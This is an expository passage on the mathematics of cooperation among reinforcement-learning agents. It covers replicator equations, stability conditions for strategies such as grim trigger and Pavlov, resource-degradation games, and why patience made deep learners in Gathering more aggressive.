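Solving a game shows how that game works, but this is different from explaining the world. For example, it is easy to see why the constant escapement rule works in the single-species model. But in the three-species simulations of Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, the rule did worst once the manager fished both competitors and so starved the predator, which the single-species model leaves out.

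The omission looked minor because the effects of the species on one another were about a tenth as strong as the growth rates of the fished stocks, which made the fishery close to two separate single-species fisheries. The simple rules performed worse than the network only when fishing both competitors removed the predator's alternative food.

The trained network did better but didn't provide this explanation. The researchers found it by plotting the policy and checking which species had crashed, which they could do only because they had put the predator in the simulator. A theorist could also add a predator to the equations, but it is hard to know beforehand that the predator matters. Solving a single-species model doesn't reveal this, because the algebra is correct whether or not a predator is present.

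## Equations that describe learning agents

Some researchers write equations for how agents learn, so that they can derive formulas and still study learning agents. If the equations are simple enough, researchers can work out by hand where learning settles and how this depends on the payoffs and the discount factor.

### From evolution to learning

The starting point is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how strategies spread by natural selection. Let xᵢ be the share of a population that uses strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population:

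dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Strategies that earn more than average become more common, and the rest decline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has 55 per cent after two units and 14 per cent after four. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, cooperators do better only while they are more than half the population. A population therefore moves to full cooperation if it starts with more than half cooperators, and to full defection if it starts with less than half. The starting points that lead to an outcome are called its basin of attraction.

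The same equation can describe a single learner. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, explain the link: a population with a mix of types corresponds to one agent with a mix of actions. Geng and colleagues derive such an equation for actor–critic learners, which store a policy and a separate estimate of how good each action is:

dX(o, a)/dt = (α/τ) · X(o, a) · [Q(o, a) − Q̄(o)]

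X(o, a) is the probability of action a after observation o, and Q̄(o) is the average value of the agent's actions after o under its current policy. The learning rate α and the setting τ, which controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices, affect only the speed of learning. Because Q includes discounted future rewards, the equation also works in games where the world changes.

Evolution and reinforcement learning are different processes, even where their equations are similar. Evolutionary models of society usually assume that people copy whoever is doing better. As Barfuss and colleagues point out, this requires people to see one another's strategies and results and to agree on what counts as success, which fits poorly for a large fleet and a small boat. A reinforcement learner needs only its own rewards. Evolution also selects among whole strategies by their total payoff, whereas a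 Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each situation. Wang, Fu and Chen (2024) note in *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems at the interface of game theory* that learning can therefore settle at a point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor evolutionarily stable.

### Taking the luck out of learning

A real learner never sees average payoffs. It sees one reward at a time, and each depends partly on chance. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, shows how to remove the chance. The agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a higher β makes them favour the best-rated action more strongly. After each step, they correct their estimates by α times the prediction error, the difference between what they got and what they expected. Barfuss replaces this error with its average over everything that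 could have happened under the current policies, written δ̄. The policy then changes by a fixed rule:

X_new(s, a) = X_old(s, a) · e^(αβ·δ̄(s, a)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent cooperates 50 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its average error is 1 lower for cooperating than for defecting. If αβ = 0.1, one update lowers its probability of cooperating to 47.5 per cent. When αβ is very small, a replicator equation closely approximates these updates.

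These are the idealised agents described earlier, which gather so much experience between policy changes that they learn as if they had a perfect model. Barfuss adds that agents could get the same result by replaying an unlimited store of past experience.

The equations contain no random numbers, so the same starting point always leads to the same end, and a computer can quickly map where every starting point leads. Barfuss and colleagues do this for two agents who can contribute to a public good. Each gets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets −2 and its partner 3. Each agent that doesn't contribute adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1 per cent at each step, whatever the agents do.

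The agents started from 250 random policies at each discount factor. Below about 0.7 they always ended up defecting, and above about 0.85 they always ended up cooperating. In between, the outcome depended on the starting policy. It also depended on whether the discount factor was rising or falling. When it rose slowly while the agents kept learning, they defected until it reached about 0.83, and when it fell again, they cooperated until it was back to about 0.7.

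Near the boundary between the two basins, some policies seemed to have settled after about 180 steps. They barely changed for more than 200 further steps, then moved to very different outcomes. Stopping the run during that period would have given the wrong result, and the same could happen in a deep-learning experiment.

### A test for stable policies

Geng and colleagues go further and derive conditions that can be written in a line. Their method has four steps:

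1. Pick a candidate rule that tells each agent which action to take after each observation.
2. Assume that everyone follows it apart from occasional exploration. Each agent then faces a fixed environment.
3. Calculate what every action is worth if the agent takes it once and follows the rule afterwards: Q(o, a) = r(o, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | o, a) Q(o′, g(o′)). Here g(o′) is the action that the rule prescribes after the next observation.
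4. Check whether the prescribed action is strictly the best after every observation, for every agent.

Step 3 is a Bellman equation without the maximum, so it is a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. Geng and colleagues prove that a rule that passes the test in step 4 is a stable resting point for Q-learners, meaning that they return to it after a slight disturbance to their estimates. If some other action is strictly better after even one observation, Q-learners cannot settle on the rule. Passing the test also guarantees stability for actor–critic learners.

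The proof works by showing that non-stationarity disappears when the agents' value estimates are accurate enough. If every prescribed action is worth at least 0.4 more than the alternatives, and every estimate is off by less than 0.2, all agents still prefer the prescribed actions and their behaviour doesn't change. Each agent then effectively faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning corrects the errors in its estimates.

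When agents see the full state, a game theorist would use much the same test to find equilibria that hold in every situation, including those the agents' strategies never lead to. The new result is that learners who start near such an equilibrium will converge to it.

### Grim trigger, Pavlov and tit-for-tat

In the repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets −1. The agents see only the last pair of moves, so there are four possible observations and sixteen possible rules.

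**Grim trigger** prescribes cooperation only after mutual cooperation. In that case, cooperating is better than defecting when γ is above c/b, or 1/3, as shown in the previous section. After any other pair of moves, the partner will defect whatever the agent does, so cooperating only lowers the agent's reward by 1.

Under **Pavlov**, an agent cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperating is better when γ is above 1/2. After a mismatch, the partner defects in the next round. The agent should then defect too, which restores cooperation in the round after, because cooperating would earn 1 less and delay the recovery.

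Tit-for-tat fails at every discount factor. Suppose the agent cooperated last round and the partner defected. If the agent retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the agent gets 3, −1, 3, −1, repeating. If it cooperates instead, it gets 2 every round, which is better when γ is above 1/3. The agent faces the same two payoff streams after mutual cooperation, since defecting would start the same cycle. It therefore does best to cooperate in both situations if γ is above 1/3 and to defect in both if γ is below 1/3, whereas tit-for-tat requires it to defect in the first and cooperate in the second.

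Mutual tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium for patient players who never make mistakes, because neither player ever has a defection to retaliate against. Learners that explore sometimes defect, so they do face the choice to retaliate, and they learn that retaliating doesn't increase their reward.

Exploration also shifts the other thresholds. With b = 3 and c = 1, the formulas give these ranges for γ:

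| Rule | Almost no exploration | Exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| always defect | any | any |
| grim trigger | above 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| Pavlov | above 0.50 | above 0.65 |
| tit-for-tat | never stable | never stable |
| always cooperate | never stable | never stable |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on the discount factor because a very patient agent gains by trying to cooperate after a breakdown. If its partner happens to explore at the same moment, mutual cooperation resumes. Pavlov has no upper limit, but at exploration rates above about 0.23, no discount factor is high enough for it. In simulations with b = 5 and γ = 0.999, agents that began by defecting learned Pavlov.

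### When defection damages the environment

In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed that cooperation can evolve when defection degrades the players' shared environment, so it does not always need a partner who retaliates. They studied how strategies spread through a population. Geng and colleagues use a two-state game from that work to ask whether individuals can learn to cooperate from their own rewards.

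The benefit of a partner's cooperation is b_A in a productive state and a smaller b_B in a degraded one. Mutual cooperation keeps or restores the productive state, and any defection leads to the degraded one. The agents see the state but not each other's past moves. Let b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1, and suppose that both agents follow the rule of always cooperating:

- In the productive state, cooperating for two rounds earns 2 + 2γ. Defecting once earns 3, and then 0.5 while the environment recovers. Cooperating is better when 2 + 2γ > 3 + 0.5γ.
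- In the degraded state, cooperating earns 0.5 and then 2. Defecting earns 1.5 and then 0.5, because the recovery takes one round longer. Cooperating is better when 0.5 + 2γ > 1.5 + 0.5γ.

Both conditions reduce to γ > 2/3, or in general:

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

Unconditional cooperation can never be stable in an ordinary repeated donation game, because defection goes unpunished. Here, damage to the resource punishes defection, but mild damage may not be enough to deter it. If b_B were 2 or more, no discount factor below 1 would satisfy the condition.

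The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of two fishers sharing a lake, where harvesting lightly every year is stable when γ is above one half.

A second rule, cooperating in the productive state and defecting in the degraded one, also passes the test. It needs only γ > c/b_A, which is 1/3 in this example, because the degraded state then lasts forever and is a harsher punishment. Like grim trigger, it performs poorly when agents explore. In the simulations, agents that started out defecting consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

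Reputation can also replace a partner's memory. Suppose agents meet a new partner each round, and an agent that defects gets a bad reputation, which its next partner notices with probability q. If everyone refuses to help partners they know have a bad reputation, a defector saves c now and loses b in the next round with probability q. Cooperating with partners in good standing is therefore stable when γq > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners must notice a bad reputation at least 37 per cent of the time.

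### Larger groups

In the group version, each of k players either cooperates by contributing c to a pool or defects by contributing nothing. The pool grows by a factor of r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded state, and all k players share it equally. The chance that the environment degrades equals the fraction of players who defect, and the environment recovers only when everyone cooperates.

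When everyone else cooperates in the productive state, a lone defector saves c but loses its share of what that payment would have produced, so it gains c(1 − r_A/k). It also adds 1/k to the chance of spending the next round in the degraded state, which would cost it c(r_A − r_B). Cooperating is better when the discounted risk outweighs the gain:

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

No other condition is needed if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, because restoring a degraded environment is then also worthwhile. Geng and colleagues used r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, which limit the group size to 4.4 even when γ is almost 1. Groups of three or four can therefore sustain cooperation, but in groups of five each player's effect on the environment is too small. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

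If players instead never restore a degraded environment, the limit at γ = 0.99 rises to about 180 players. This assumes that they don't explore. With exploration, someone in a group that large would eventually defect at random and degrade the environment, which would then practically never recover.

### Why noise can help

Always defecting is stable in all these games when exploration is rare, so under the equations, agents that start there should stay there. In the simulations, they often leave by chance. Each agent averages a batch of B interactions before it updates its estimates. The noise in the update is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. With a small batch, a few lucky results can make cooperation look better than defection for long enough that both agents switch.

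Geng and colleagues work out how often this happens in a one-shot Stag Hunt, for a learner that plays against a copy of itself and rarely explores. The rates depend mainly on these terms:

- from defection to cooperation: exp[ −(B/α) · (P − S)²/(R − S)² ]
- from cooperation to defection: exp[ −(B/α) · (R − T)²/(T − P)² ]

The numerator of each fraction is the advantage that bad luck has to overcome. The denominator measures how widely the results of the rarely tried action vary, which matters because the agent has few samples of it. With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, the fraction is 1/16 for leaving defection and 1/4 for leaving cooperation, so agents leave defection far more often. If T were 3.5 and P were 2.5, the fractions would be 0.39 and 0.25, and noise would favour defection instead.

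Larger batches make both kinds of switch exponentially rarer. Simulated agents that started out defecting reached cooperation sooner with smaller batches and in sparser networks, where each agent has fewer neighbours and collects fewer interactions between updates.

Leibo and colleagues' finding that a larger "batch" reduced defection does not contradict this, because they use "batch" to mean an agent's whole store of past experience, whereas Geng and colleagues use "batch size" to mean the number of interactions that go into one update.

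### Why patience made deep learners fight

In these equations, patience supports cooperation. The deep learners of Leibo and colleagues defected more when they were more patient, both in Gathering and in Wolfpack. For Gathering, the two results are compatible. The advantage of cooperating over defecting always has two parts:

(reward now from cooperating − reward now from defecting) + γ · (value of what follows cooperation − value of what follows defection)

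A higher γ gives more weight to the second part, whether that part favors cooperation or defection. In the donation games, defection brings more reward now, but cooperation brings more later because the partner keeps cooperating or the environment stays productive. Agents therefore cooperate only if they are patient enough, with γ above a threshold. In Gathering, an attack takes time now and brings more reward later. With the numbers in the earlier example, attacking is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.92, so agents live in peace only if they are less patient than that.

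Gathering also lacks both mechanisms that reward patience in the equations. The agents act only on the current image, so a victim cannot remember an attack and retaliate later. Each apple grows back after a fixed time, however many the agents take, so restraint does not protect the supply. In a game with the beam and one of these mechanisms, patience would encourage both attacks and restraint, and the net effect would depend on the game's parameters.

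Wolfpack does not fit this explanation. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick reward for a larger one later, so patience should favor cooperation. A high discount factor may make learning harder, because each estimate relies more on other estimates of distant rewards. Cooperation is the harder policy to learn in Wolfpack, so it might be affected most. The 2017 experiments cannot test this explanation.

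### What the equations leave out

The conditions hold exactly for very small learners. An agent in the repeated donation game needs a table of eight values, one for each action after each of four observations, and an agent in the two-state game needs four. A table covering every possible image in Gathering would be too large to store. The proof assumes that each table entry is corrected separately, so it does not apply to a neural network, where correcting the value of one action also changes the estimates for others.

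The analyst must know the rewards and the environment dynamics to write the equations, though the agents don't need to know either. The derivations assume that agents learn slowly enough for the environment to settle into its long-run pattern between policy changes. Barfuss also excludes environments with a state that nobody can leave, such as a fishery that can die out for good.

The simulations are a limited check on the equations, even for small learners. The simulations of the repeated game, the two-state game and the group game all use a discount factor γ of 0.999, far above the thresholds for the first two. They show that agents can learn to cooperate where the equations allow it, but not that cooperation breaks down just below the predicted threshold.

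Some results for deep learners agree with the equations. The small deep Q-network that Bertrand and colleagues trained in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned Pavlov, one of the two cooperative rules that pass the test.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) provide a looser comparison in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. They placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks, where each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the neighbour's last move. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and γ was 0.99. On random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. This outcome was less common on sparser networks and on those with longer paths between agents.

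This matches the direction of Geng and colleagues' simulation result for sparse networks, but it does not confirm their explanation, because Son and colleagues did not vary the noise separately. The widespread defection doesn't refute the reputation formula either, because the formula describes agents that see their own reputation as well as their partner's. Q-learning credits an action with later effects only through what the agent observes next, so agents that can't see their own reputation will struggle to learn what a good one is worth.

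Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners, which the equations above do not include. Mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent when agents could identify their opponent but saw only its last move, because defectors could seek out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. When agents saw an opponent's last five or ten moves, identifying it no longer made a significant difference.

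### A proposal to join the two fields

Barfuss and colleagues want to make this kind of work a field of its own, called collective reinforcement learning dynamics. The group includes Hilbe from the evolutionary side and Leibo and Edward Hughes from the deep-learning side. In their account, complexity scientists try to understand cooperation before improving it, using small models in which "cooperate" is a ready-made action. Researchers in multi-agent learning work in the opposite order, using large environments where agents have to discover how to cooperate. Barfuss and colleagues hope the new field will give complexity scientists a better account of how individuals think and learn, and help multi-agent learning researchers see why their simulations turn out as they do.

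Much of the proposal lists open questions. Nobody yet has a general theory of which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group. It is also unclear how curiosity, an internal model of the world, or an understanding of other minds would affect cooperation, and which results still hold in large groups of dissimilar agents.

Barfuss warns that reducing a large environment to a single empirical payoff matrix can mislead. Suppose two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each can also walk away and collect a pot of gold worth more than any payoff in the dilemma. Both take the gold, so there is no dilemma, but an analyst who compared only the cooperating and defecting policies would still find one.

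Barfuss and colleagues propose reducing a large game to a few important states instead of a single payoff table. Gathering might need only four: both agents in play, only the first, only the second, or neither. Researchers could estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from recorded games, calculate the discount factor at which attacking becomes worthwhile, and then train deep learners with discount factors above and below that value. If the learners started to attack only well above it, or not at all, the difference would show how much their behavior depends on the difficulty of learning to aim.
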